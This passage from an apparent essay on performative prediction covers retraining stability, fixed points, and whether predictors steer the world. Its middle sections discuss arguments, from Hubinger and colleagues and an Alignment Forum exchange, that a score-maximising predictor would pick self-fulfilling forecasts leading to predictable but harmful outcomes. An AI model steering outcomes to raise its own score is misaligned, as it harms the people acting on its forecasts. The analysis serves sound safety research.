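Chance also affects models that are retrained on a fresh batch of data each round. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* separates the error in each new model into the sampling error of the latest batch and the error carried over from earlier models, which helped to produce that batch. For a straight-line response with a slope of 0.9, the variance of the forecast eventually reaches 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times what one batch alone would produce. In the paper's experiments, standard confidence regions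 that ignored the carried-over error missed the stable model much more often than they should have, even after repeated retraining.

### A guarantee for weak influence

Most models make predictions about many people at once, using many adjustable parameters. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, gave a condition under which retraining such a model must settle. The condition involves three quantities:

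- Sensitivity is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work it would take to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
- Smoothness limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- Curvature is how steeply, at a minimum, the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. It measures how firmly the data hold the model in place.

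Let ρ be sensitivity times smoothness, divided by curvature. Perdomo and colleagues prove that deploying and retraining each of two models leaves them at most ρ times as far apart as before. If ρ is below 1, there is therefore exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting model. In the worst case, cutting the initial error by a factor of 100 takes 7 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 44 rounds if it is 0.9, and about 460 rounds if it is 0.99.

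For a single probability and the Brier score, smoothness and curvature are equal and cancel, so ρ is the largest absolute slope of the response map. Between any two fixed points, the map rises by as much as the forecast does, so its average slope is 1. A map with two fixed points therefore can't meet the condition. Where the guarantee applies, the starting point doesn't affect where the learner comes to rest, and situations like the committee's can't arise.

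Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for gradient steps, but it requires even weaker influence. With a single probability and the Brier score, the steepest slope must be below one half, a limit that comes from the method of proof. Treutlein and Hudson's local result needs only a slope below 1 at the fixed point, but it covers only learners that start nearby. Neither result guarantees that the resting point is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which such methods converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

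### What can go wrong beyond it

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may fail to settle if any one of the three conditions is missing. If the loss has no curvature, even a tiny influence can keep retraining from settling. In one of their examples, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is θ times a small positive constant, and the loss is proportional to θ times the outcome. A developer who deploys θ = 1 sees a small positive outcome and concludes that −1 would have been the best model. After deploying −1, the developer sees a small negative outcome and goes back to 1. The only stable model is 0, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point, because the loss is always lowest at one of the extremes and the data only determine which one.

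Thresholds cause a different kind of failure. If the outcome jumps as the forecast crosses a cutoff, there may be no stable forecast. On the road from Perdomo's example, which jams whenever the announced chance of a jam is below 50%, a fully retrained forecaster alternates between 0% and 100%. Such jumps are probably common. Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed level, and schools may offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff. If the treatment or help works, outcomes change suddenly at the cutoff.

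If the response is continuous and the parameters stay within fixed limits, an ordinary convex loss guarantees that a stable model exists, however strong the influence, but finding it can be hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once ρ is above 1, the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists call such problems PPAD-complete, and a fast method that solves every case is unlikely to exist.

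Their proof hides a hard problem inside the behaviour of a population. Take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose that people respond to a model x in such a way that retraining returns

(1 − λ)x + λT(x)

where λ is a small positive number. Retraining mostly gives the developer the same model back, with a slight pull towards T(x). It leaves a model unchanged only if T does too, so a developer who found a stable model would have solved the hard problem. Because λ is small, ρ is only just above 1. The pull is also weak, so the developer has to find the stable model more precisely. With squared-error loss and a straight-line response, if a model must be stable to within 0.001, the problem is already hard when ρ is about 1.07.

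Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't assume anything about computational hardness. If a developer can learn about the population only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns, then under any retraining scheme the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst-case results, and they require several parameters. A fixed point for one probability is easy to find if the response is continuous. The forecaster can announce 50%, check whether the event happens more or less often than that, and continue in the half that must contain a fixed point. Ten rounds narrow it down to a tenth of a percentage point if each round has enough observations. Nobody has shown that real populations behave like the ones in the proof. But the results mean that a large model with strong influence might never come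 to rest at any fixed point, including a harmful one.

### Settling on a mixture

A learner that never settles on one model can still settle in a weaker sense. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, considers a developer who keeps every model produced in training and picks one at random for each use. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that result from using the mixture, so a developer looking at those data would see no reason to switch to one model.

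Their main result is that every "no-regret" learner produces a stable mixture. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. A learner has no regret if its average regret falls to zero over time, whatever the data. This comparison also ignores the learner's influence, since a different model might have led to different data.

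The proof is short because no-regret algorithms are already designed to work against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next example. A population that reacts to the model is no worse than such an opponent, so the guarantee still holds. The remaining differences between individual observations and their expected values average out. The result doesn't require continuity or any limit on how strongly people react. It also holds when people respond to the whole history of past models, as music listeners may respond to years of recommendations.

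Online gradient descent, which updates the model after every example in gradually shrinking steps, is a no-regret learner for convex losses. When it forecasts a single probability and is scored with the Brier score, a standard choice of step size makes it identical to the averaging forecaster from the urn. After 10,000 rounds, no fixed forecast could be expected to beat the mixture of its past forecasts by more than about 0.001 per round.

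On the road that jams whenever the forecast is below 50%, an averaging forecaster who starts at 0% then announces 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. The announcements approach 50%, and the road jams about half the time. Over many days the forecaster looks accurate, and the average loss falls towards 0.25, the loss of a constant 50% forecast. But each day's announcement is badly wrong, because a jam is certain at 43% and impossible at 50%.

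This is why a stable mixture is a weaker result than a stable forecast. Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter version of regret, in which the rival forecaster knows each announced forecast p and can predict the true probability f(p). If the response is continuous, a learner has no regret by this standard exactly when the average gap between f(p) and p falls to zero. Its forecasts may still keep moving between fixed points. The averaging forecaster in the road example has no regret by Farina and Perdomo's standard, but would have a lot by Treutlein and Hudson's.

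Mixtures can also be hard to find, because the developer must deploy many models and watch how people respond to each. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments their newer method needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and grows only slowly as the developer demands more precision. They also show that when ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in such a mixture to get one stable model, so randomising is needed only when influence is stronger than that.

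Farina and Perdomo use the no-regret result to explain why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. This explanation seems right if "runaway" means that developers keep replacing models that fail on their own data. But people receive individual forecasts rather than the average, and a mixture can treat two identical patients differently.

### Several learners at once

Many forecasters may influence the same people. Suppose four of them publish forecasts of the same event, and raising any one forecast by one percentage point raises the event's true probability by 0.3 points. Each forecaster alone has a ρ of 0.3, well within the guarantee. But if all four raise their forecasts by one point, the probability rises by 1.2 points. All four then retrain upwards and the disturbance grows, which a developer testing one model in isolation would not detect.

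Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a general test for such groups. Their matrix records how far each learner's deployment can move each other learner's best response. Retraining settles on a unique stable combination if the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which the network amplifies a disturbance each round, is below 1. The spectral radius depends on who influences whom. If one firm moves a second firm's data with a strength of 3, and the second moves the first's with a strength of only 0.2, the spectral radius is about 0.77, and both settle. An earlier test, which combined all the influences regardless of direction, couldn't have guaranteed this.

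Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which every learner that relies on its own local information keeps losing at a steady rate, at least for a limited number of rounds that grows as the spectral radius approaches 1. This is compatible with the result about mixtures, which also covers several learners with influence of any strength, because the two results measure loss differently. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare each deployment with the best response to conditions in that round, whereas the result about mixtures compares the whole sequence with one fixed model. A learner that always adapts slightly late can do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

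Whether learners settle also depends on how fast they learn. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that competing predictors can reach a stable and optimal result under suitable conditions, but that the same kind of system can become unstable, and even formally chaotic, if the predictors update too aggressively.

### Signals that the model does not control

Moritz Hardt, who helped prove the 2020 guarantee, gives a more optimistic account in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). He assumes that part of every outcome is independent of the model. For example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases the time people spend on them. But a video's quality also affects how long people watch it, and quality doesn't depend on the prediction.

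Let f* be the stable signal, here quality, and let h be the prediction in use. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is αf* + βh, where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. Under squared error, retraining makes this average the next prediction. At a fixed point f, the prediction must reproduce itself:

f = αf* + βf

(1 − β)f = αf*

f = αf*/(1 − β)

Each round multiplies the distance from this fixed point by β, so the effect of the starting prediction shrinks to zero if β is between −1 and 1. Feedback inflates all the predictions by the same factor, so the platform ends up ranking videos by quality. This is true even if watch time is 10% quality and 90% the model's own influence. The fixed point is then 0.1f*/(1 − 0.9) = f*, and 99% of any initial error is gone after 44 rounds. For stronger positive feedback, Hardt obtains the same ranking by penalising large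 predictions or rescaling them after each round.

If this held in general, it would greatly limit the argument about harmful fixed points, because a learner that knew nothing about its influence would still find something real. How much it limits the argument depends on two assumptions.

One is that the response is a straight line, which can cross the diagonal at most once. The committee's response is curved, and no signal determines which of its two outcomes it reaches. Hardt extends the analysis to some curved responses, including one in which the log-odds of an event are a straight-line function of the predicted log-odds. But if the feedback is strong and nothing restrains it, the outcome there also depends on the starting forecast. Suppose each round doubles the predicted log-odds and adds a signal of 0.2. A forecast of 50% then leads to a 55% chance, so the signal favours the event.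 A forecaster who starts at 48% will see the chance rise towards certainty, but one who starts at 43% will see it fall towards zero. Hardt's penalty would remove this dependence, but a developer has to choose to use it.

The other assumption is that feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt works out the case where it varies. Item x, with signal s(x) and feedback β(x), has the fixed point s(x)/(1 − β(x)), so each item has its own inflation factor. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.9. The first settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the second at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the video with half the quality ends up with a prediction two and a half times as high.

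If both predictions start at zero, the reversal appears in the fifth round. The better video leads through the fourth, 1.88 to 1.72, then falls behind in the fifth, 1.94 to 2.05. A different start would change the timing but not the final order. Hardt notes that with unequal feedback the fixed point need not be proportional to the signal, but still concludes that the ranking by stable signal survives, explicitly including cases with unequal effects. That conclusion holds only if differences in feedback are too small to outweigh differences in signal. On a real platform, the differences in feedback may well be large enough to do so, because some videos depend heavily on prominent placement and others have viewers who search for them by name.

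A developer could detect the problem from the record of past models. In Hardt's model, the feedback equals the ratio of each change in a prediction to the change before it. The second video's first three predictions are 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355, so the changes are 0.45 and 0.405, and their ratio is 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 × 0.5 from 0.95 gives the signal, 0.5, long before retraining settles. The calculation requires exact averages, and a signal and feedback that stay constant from round to round. If viewers' tastes are also changing, the ratio no longer isolates the model's influence.

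## Whether a myopic predictor favours a predictable world

When a response map has several fixed points, something has to determine which one a predictor reaches. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that the pursuit of accuracy can do so, even in a predictor with episodic myopia. The argument has four steps:

1. When somebody asks the model about the future, it may reason about the effects of its own answer.
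2. More than one answer may be self-consistent, that is, a fixed point.
3. A model that maximises accuracy does best by giving the answer whose outcome is most certain.
4. Highly predictable worlds are seldom good ones.

### From accuracy to predictability

Historical text gives a model no reason to account for its own influence on the world. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it gives no reason to ignore that influence either, since it contains no case where the model's prediction should have changed the world but didn't. The text does include people reasoning about how others will react to their forecasts. A model could reason the same way about its own predictions of next year, because the world will then contain predictive models and people who consult them. Even an answer that nobody reads could affect the world if other AI systems guess what it will be and act on their guess.

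A model might cut this reasoning short by assuming some typical prediction, or by following the loop for only a few rounds. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody would know what the model had assumed.

The main example is a forecast that a share price will fall, which comes true because people sell. The model's owners trade on its forecast, and the model takes this into account in its predictions. A forecast of a steady price might also have come true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes even a purely predictive AI in this position as effectively free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide.

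The third step gives the model a reason to choose. Suppose that after a forecast of stability, the share ends the year around £100, with a standard deviation of £20. After a forecast of collapse, lenders and customers abandon the company, and the share ends around £10, with a standard deviation of £2. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss of an accurate forecast is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how widely the possibilities are spread. For a bell curve, the entropy is the logarithm of the standard deviation plus a constant. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore

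ln 20 − ln 2 = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

in favour of the collapse. Put another way, the collapse forecast typically gives ten times as much probability to the price that actually occurs. Both forecasts are accurate, but a predictor that ranks them by score will announce the collapse.

Hubinger and colleagues call such an outcome overdetermined. They acknowledge that the best-scoring answer will often lie slightly away from the fixed point, as Oesterheld and colleagues proved, and that exact fixed points may be hard to compute. Neither fact reduces the problem much, because a model that finds only an approximate solution has the same incentive to make the outcome predictable.

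The fourth step is more convincing for some questions than for others. If the question is whether a bank will fail, a bank that is certain to survive is exactly as predictable as one that is certain to fail, and a well-run railway is easier to predict than a badly run one. The step is stronger for a model that forecasts whole documents or hours of video, because the model has to predict what people will say and do. People with many options are hard to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. A preference for predictability would still do little harm where forecasts have little effect on events.

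They also don't assume that models will generally maximise accuracy. They think some plausibly could, and that a model maximising an unknown quantity instead would be even more dangerous. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) says only that a predictor scored against real outcomes could in principle lower its loss by picking a convenient self-fulfilling answer.

### Refusing to act on bad forecasts

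People can abandon any plan that the model predicts will end in catastrophe, which might seem an easy defence. A forecast of disaster is not self-consistent if people would respond by acting to prevent it.

People can only reject futures that look bad to them. A predictor might have three self-consistent forecasts to choose from. The first describes an obvious disaster and is almost certain to come true. The second describes a future that sounds pleasant but would be miserable to live in, and is fairly certain to come true. The third describes a good future with many surprises. If people refuse to bring about the disaster, a predictor that maximises its score will choose the second forecast, because it is more certain than the third. Hubinger and colleagues expect such mistakes to be common, because distant futures are likely to be complex and unfamiliar, and people are not very good at judging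 them. Refusal also fails when a forecast gives each person a reason to act on it, as a predicted fall in price gives each shareholder a reason to sell.

With an influence-blind learner, refusal would remove the obvious disaster in the same way, but the greater certainty of the pleasant-sounding future would not lead the learner to favour it.

The whole argument applies only to a forecaster that maximises its score. The first step can also apply to a stop-gradient forecaster, but the third cannot. Neither step applies to a forecaster with no model of its own effect.

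Episodic myopia blocks none of the steps, because the answer and its outcome belong to the same episode. It should block some other strategies that Hubinger and colleagues mention, such as changing how many questions people ask. But they say even this might fail if developers feed a model's output back into it many times, because the model may be unable to tell which prediction in the chain it is computing. It could then have an incentive to choose early predictions that make later ones easier, even though its objective covers only the current one.

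### An argument that its author withdrew

A 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, made a similar argument without limiting it to score-maximisers. In its main example, a predictive model watches an AI laboratory through a camera, and the researchers consult it about projects and hiring. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, each suspect the other of plotting. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he may spread rumours about her, and she may then denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he may try to make peace. According to the post, the model would output whichever future was simpler to predict. In the post's most extreme example, a very powerful predictor finds a speech that makes its listeners repeat it and then kill themselves.

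One commenter replied that the existence of several fixed points does not mean a predictor will choose the one with the best score. The commenter's example was reflective oracles, theoretical machines that answer questions about programs that can consult the same machine. Such questions can have several self-consistent answers with different scores, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which is correct. The author answered that training optimises the whole network, including any part that searches for fixed points, and would therefore favour searches that find high-scoring ones.

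The commenter then described an algorithm that does not do this. It starts with an oracle set at 0.5, simulates a million worlds that consult this oracle, and works out which answer would have been correct for those worlds. It moves the oracle 1% of the way towards that answer and repeats the procedure about ten thousand times. In the commenter's example, the oracle first moves to 0.505 and ends close to 1, although another stable setting has a lower expected loss.

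The same thing can happen with a public forecast. Suppose that a forecaster announces the chance that a ceasefire will last the month, and both armies read the announcement before deciding whether to hold back. Let the response map be

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.05)(p − 0.3)(p − 0.6)

Forecasts of 5% and 60% are attracting fixed points, and 30% is a repelling one. An influence-blind learner that starts at 50% sees the ceasefire hold about 51% of the time, raises its forecast, and ends at 60%. Its expected squared penalty is 0.24 there and would be 0.0475 at the 5% fixed point, but it never compares the two. A score-maximiser would announce 0%. The ceasefire would then hold 1.35% of the time, and the expected penalty would be 0.0135.

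In this example, the more predictable world is the worse one, and the influence-blind learner does not end up there. But if it had started at 20%, it would have ended at 5%.

The author eventually concluded that the argument was wrong, and explained why with an example. Suppose a model generates future A 70% of the time and future B 30% of the time, and whichever future it generates comes true. The data will then contain 70% A and 30% B, which is what the model already predicts. Training will make its descriptions of each future more accurate without making B more common, even if B is much easier to predict.

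The logarithmic loss shows why this is so. Let w be the probability that the model gives to A, and let q be the probability that it gives to the observed details if A happens. When A happens, the loss is

−log(w × q) = −log w − log q

The first term depends only on how often the model predicts A, and the second only on how well it predicts the details. An influence-blind update to w therefore does not depend on the details.

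For instance, suppose the details of A have an entropy of 5 bits and those of B only 1 bit. At a 70% chance of A, the model's expected loss is about 4.7 bits, of which 0.9 comes from uncertainty about which future will happen. It could reduce this loss to 1 bit by always predicting B. A score-maximiser would do that, but an influence-blind learner has no reason to change its 70% prediction, though chance variation in a small sample might shift it.

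The author kept a weaker claim, that the model's learning bias should influence which fixed points it reaches, favouring simpler ones. A learning bias is a tendency to find some patterns before others that fit the data equally well. This claim seems plausible, because if a model learns a simple pattern first, people will start reacting to it before the model can express a more complicated one. But a simple pattern need not have the best score, and the author no longer thought that the model would be optimising the future.

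### When feedback favours reliable prophecies

A comment in a related 2019 discussion complicates this picture by describing a machine that learns how often A and B happen and samples its prediction from those frequencies. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't account for its influence on the outcome, but it still ends up always predicting B.

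If p is the share of rounds in which the machine predicts A, then A happens in a share 0.99p of rounds, so the only fixed point is p = 0. With full retraining on exact frequencies, the share of A halves about every 69 rounds. The machine moves towards the prediction that fulfils itself more reliably, much as a score-maximiser would, although it never compares the two predictions.

However, reliability in this sense is different from predictability. Suppose the numbers are reversed, so that a prediction of A always comes true while a prediction of B fails 1% of the time. The machine will then end up always predicting A, even if A has 5 bits of unpredictable detail and B has 1. A score-maximiser would still choose B, because the small chance of failure lowers its score much less than the extra detail of A would. So feedback may lead an influence-blind learner to either the more or the less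 predictable world, depending on which predictions tend to fail.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a training method that depends on separating these two kinds of selection. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after deployment. This restriction would prevent selection by score. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without favouring any of them. But they allow developers to add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, and the predictor's earlier answers may have helped to cause those outcomes. Feedback could therefore still build up from one run to the next, unless the new predictor correctly identifies which outcomes its predecessor caused.

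### The Predict-O-Matic

Much of the 2019 discussion concerned a short story by Abram Demski in which the characters disagree about what a machine called the Predict-O-Matic will do. An intern argues that several predictions will be self-consistent and that the machine will have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations, so it might go in circles or wander forever.

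In Demski's story, an economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from knowing something that others do not. A trader can gain by causing an event that surprises everyone else, so a market may reward people for making the world less predictable. Demski later described a related idea, raised by the story's engineer, as speculative. Still, the comparison suggests that whether a predictor favours a predictable world depends on how it is scored. A predictor scored on its own error benefits from a predictable world, but one scored on how far it beats its rivals may benefit from surprises that only it can foresee.

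Demski wrote afterwards that the story was partly meant to end with nobody being right. Demski's own view on the intern's point was close to the mathematician's. Some theoretical algorithms list the fixed points and choose between them, but this requires an exhaustive search that takes a great deal of computation. Ordinary supervised learning does not list fixed points or choose between them.

Demski did think the machine could reach a fixed point without searching for one, as with the person who tends to do whatever it predicts. That person could become steadily more regular. Suppose they drive to work on 60% of days and cycle on the rest, and the machine always predicts the more likely choice. On half the days they do what it predicts, and on the other half they follow their habit. In the first month they drive on 80% of days. If that becomes their new habit, they drive on 90% of days in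 the next month and 95% in the month after. The machine's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% although its prediction never changes.

The result depends on how the machine reports its prediction. If it instead predicted driving on a random 60% of days, the person would keep driving 60% of the time. So naming the most likely action can make people more predictable even when training never compares one future with another.

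Demski described the machine and the person as together carrying out an optimisation. If the machine learned to anticipate this process, it could predict the regular behaviour from the start. More of the convergence would then happen inside the machine, and people would have fewer rounds to notice it.

Something like this happened in an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026). Participants could take a closed box alone or with a guaranteed dollar. The box contained $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The "AI" actually made the same prediction every time. For 201 people who played five rounds, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

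The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted taking both. By the last round, only 30.6% of them were taking the closed box alone. In the other group, the share who took it alone stayed about the same. People in the first group may have learned that the closed box was always empty, so they might as well take the dollar. But it was empty because of the prediction, so the prediction still helped to fulfil itself. Those who took both boxes in that group stood to earn $1 a round, while everyone in the other group stood to earn at least $3. The prediction that became more accurate left people worse off, though no learner had chosen it for its score.

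### Fixed points without a self-model

John_Maxwell argued that a predictor without special awareness of itself would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes three ways it might.

A machine can reach a self-fulfilling forecast if it merely believes that some predictor is always right. Suppose machine A makes forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible. The story includes an important person who will consult machine B, which has an excellent record. A story in which B turns out to be wrong is implausible, so A changes B's forecast to match the ending. But the person acts on B's forecast, so A must change the ending as well. The revisions stop when the forecast and the ending agree. A does not need to know anything about itself, and B could be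 A under another description.

When a reader asked for more detail, Maxwell admitted that this might not always work, since each revision could undo the last improvement. Maxwell still expected a good search to find a fixed point, because self-consistent stories are among the most plausible. One suggested method was beam search, which develops many candidate stories at once and discards the least probable. If each candidate contains a different forecast by B, the search will discard those in which the forecast turns out to be wrong.

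Beam search could also bring back the preference for predictability. Suppose A assigns equal probability to B forecasting a fall or a rise in a share's price. A forecast fall comes true 95% of the time, and a forecast rise comes true 60% of the time. The story in which B correctly forecasts a fall then has a probability of 0.475, compared with 0.30 for a correctly forecast rise. A search that keeps only the most probable story will return the fall, the more predictable outcome, even if training never rewarded A for influencing anything.

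Another route involves a machine that tries to simulate itself. If it underestimates its computing power, it may simulate a weaker copy, which simulates an even weaker one, until a copy near the bottom crashes. The copy above then predicts what would happen in the world after the crash, the next copy up predicts what would happen in response to that prediction, and so on. Each layer applies the response map once more, so ten layers have the same effect as ten rounds of full retraining. The process starts from whatever would happen after a crash, so a fairly arbitrary event determines the basin of attraction.

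The last route needs only repeated use. Each time the operators ask a question, the machine learns what it said before and how people are likely to respond to that. Its answer changes until it settles. Two machines that know each other's predictions, but not their own, could also settle on stable answers together. The operators might think the machine settled because it had found the truth.

### What current language models do

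Maxwell's point is relevant to current language models because they seem to know little about themselves in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the same models to predict the results. The models did just as well when asked about capable AI agents in general. A model's answers about itself also predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves. More capable models showed no clear improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

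This does not rule out the first step of the argument by Hubinger and colleagues. A model with a good general theory of how AI forecasters answer and how people react could still reason about the effects of its own forecast from the outside, as Maxwell's machine does. But errors in the theory would carry over to that reasoning. When the questions were about the model itself rather than a generic agent, its answers understated harmful behaviour, so a model might also underestimate the harm its own forecasts could cause.

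Training can give a model a narrower kind of self-knowledge. In earlier experiments, models fine-tuned on facts about their own behaviour predicted that behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on its behavioural record could teach it to make narrow predictions about itself. However, the gains did not transfer broadly, and the fine-tuning changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict. This is a small version of the usual problem, in which the prediction and its target change together.

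*Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026) tested whether language models forecast share prices better after reading about reflexivity, the theory that investors' beliefs move prices and the new prices then reinforce the beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro generally improved, GPT-5 improved with 60 months of history but not with 36, and Claude 4.6 showed small and inconsistent gains. With the theory in the prompt, average accuracy in predicting whether prices would rise or fall was between 53% and 57%. The models therefore made some use of the theory, but it describes feedback between investors and prices, and the models' own forecasts played no part in that feedback.

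A more direct test would show the model a rule that makes the outcome depend on its answer. The ceasefire example would work because different kinds of predictor would give different answers. An answer of 5%, 30% or 60% would suggest that the model had accounted for its influence and looked for an accurate forecast, while an answer near 0% would suggest that it had chosen its answer by score. Any other answer would suggest that it had ignored the rule or failed to solve it. The test would be less informative about models that have to discover for themselves that people respond to their forecasts, as most deployed forecasters do.

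## What makes a fixed point harmful

To call a fixed point harmful is to compare it with something else, and there are at least three things to compare it with:

- what would have happened if nobody had made a prediction;
- what would have happened at another fixed point;
- the best outcome that any prediction, accurate or not, could have brought about.

In the example of the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, the accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. A run is 80 percentage points more likely if the newspaper has settled on 90% than if it has settled on 10%. The lowest chance of a run that any announcement can produce is about 8%, from announcing something close to 0%. The accurate forecast of 10% is only about two points above that minimum, so nearly all the harm at 90% comes from settling at the wrong fixed point rather than from accuracy itself.

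The response map covers only the numbers the newspaper can announce, so it does not show what would have happened if the newspaper had published nothing. If the bank was sound and had a 5% chance of a run without a forecast, even the 10% forecast did some harm. If the bank was already failing and had a 95% chance of a run without a forecast, the 90% forecast helped slightly.

Whether a fixed point looks harmful can also depend on what it is compared with. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites the Pygmalion effect, in which people perform better when others expect more of them. Suppose a school forecasts the chance that a pupil will pass an exam, and the response map is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 40%, so no better accurate forecast was available. But a forecast of 100% would have raised the chance to 70%. And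 if the pupil would have had a 50% chance with no forecast, making none would have been better than forecasting 40%.

Someone deciding whether to allow a forecaster at all needs to compare the outcome at its fixed point with the outcome if it made no forecasts. A developer choosing between training runs needs to compare fixed points with each other, since moving to a better one doesn't reduce accuracy. The best possible outcome seems too strict a standard for an honest forecaster, because reaching it may require telling pupils something false.

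Each comparison also depends on whose outcomes count. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a stable model can have much higher losses for some groups than for others. Common fairness methods can reduce this disparity, but they can also fail or make the model unstable.

### The learner's score and people's interests

Performative risk measures harm to the learner's score, which can be quite different from harm to people. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower becomes poorer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that supervised learning typically leaves out the borrower's loss.

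Perfect accuracy can even require people to bear a cost. Suppose applicants whose credit score starts at 50 or more will repay a loan and the rest will not. Anyone can raise their score for £100 a point, but doing so makes them no more likely to repay. A loan is worth £1,000 to each applicant. If the lender sets the cut-off at 50, everyone who starts at 40 or more will get a loan, including some who will not repay. If it sets the cut-off at 60, it will lend only to people who will repay, so it makes no mistakes. But applicants who started between 50 and 60 must now spend up to £1,000 to get a loan they already deserved.

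Economists and computer scientists call this cost to deserving applicants the social burden. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, within a broad class of assumptions about how applicants behave, a lender's performatively optimal rule imposes the highest social burden when the lender assumes applicants are perfectly rational.

A developer might try to fix this by adding people's interests to the score, but an influence-blind learner would not respond. Suppose the school reduces the penalty by 0.3 whenever the pupil passes, so that the penalty becomes

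(p − y)² − 0.3y

The learner treats y as given, so the bonus leaves its gradient at 2(p − y) and it still ends at 40%. A score-maximiser would change its announcement in response to the bonus. On this response map, it announces 0% without the bonus, which leaves the pupil with a 20% chance. With the bonus, its expected penalty is 0.14 − 0.05p, so it announces 100% and the pupil has a 70% chance.

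This makes the fifth premise stronger than it first appears. The training signal may fail to steer an influence-blind learner away from bad fixed points even when the developer has included people's welfare in it. The welfare term has an effect only if it depends directly on the forecast, and then it makes the forecast less accurate.

### When the only fixed point is the worst model

John Miller, Juan Carlos Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a learner's only stable model can be the worst one available, judged by the learner's own score. They prove it by constructing an example. In a simple version, the model is a number θ between −10 and 10, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is

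−θz + θ²/2

θ can represent the size of a trader's bet on a share, with a negative loss meaning a profit. The bet moves the price by z, the trader gains θz, and holding the bet costs θ²/2.

A trader who bets 10 moves the price by 7.5 and makes 75 − 50 = 25. Looking back, the trader sees that the best bet for a movement of 7.5 would have been 7.5, with a profit of about 28. But when the trader bets 7.5 the next time, the price moves by only 5.6 and the profit is about 14. The following bets are 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2, and they continue to shrink towards 0.

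The performative risk comes from putting z = 0.75θ into the loss:

−0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²

This is 0 when θ is 0, and −25 when θ is 10 or −10, so the trader has converged to the least profitable bet in the range. Given the data available at the time, each change looked like an improvement. Once the trader bets nothing, the price does not move, and any other bet appears to lose money.

In the general version of the example, the outcome is εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, so the performative risk is

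(γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Let ρ be εβ/γ, the measure of influence that determines whether retraining is guaranteed to converge. Retraining converges to 0 whenever ρ is below 1, but 0 is the worst model whenever ρ is above one half, so retraining is guaranteed to converge to the worst model when ρ is between one half and 1. The size of the failure depends on the range of models. If the trader could bet up to 100, the best bets would earn 2,500, and retraining would still converge to 0.

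This result concerns only the trader's score. Other people in the market may be better off at the fixed point, because the trader is no longer moving the price. The loss also does not measure accuracy, so the example does not settle whether a forecaster with a proper scoring rule could do as badly.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo shows that it could. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Perdomo also considers stricter tests. Some check calibration within groups of people, and others check for any difference between the real outcomes and coin tosses weighted by the forecasts.

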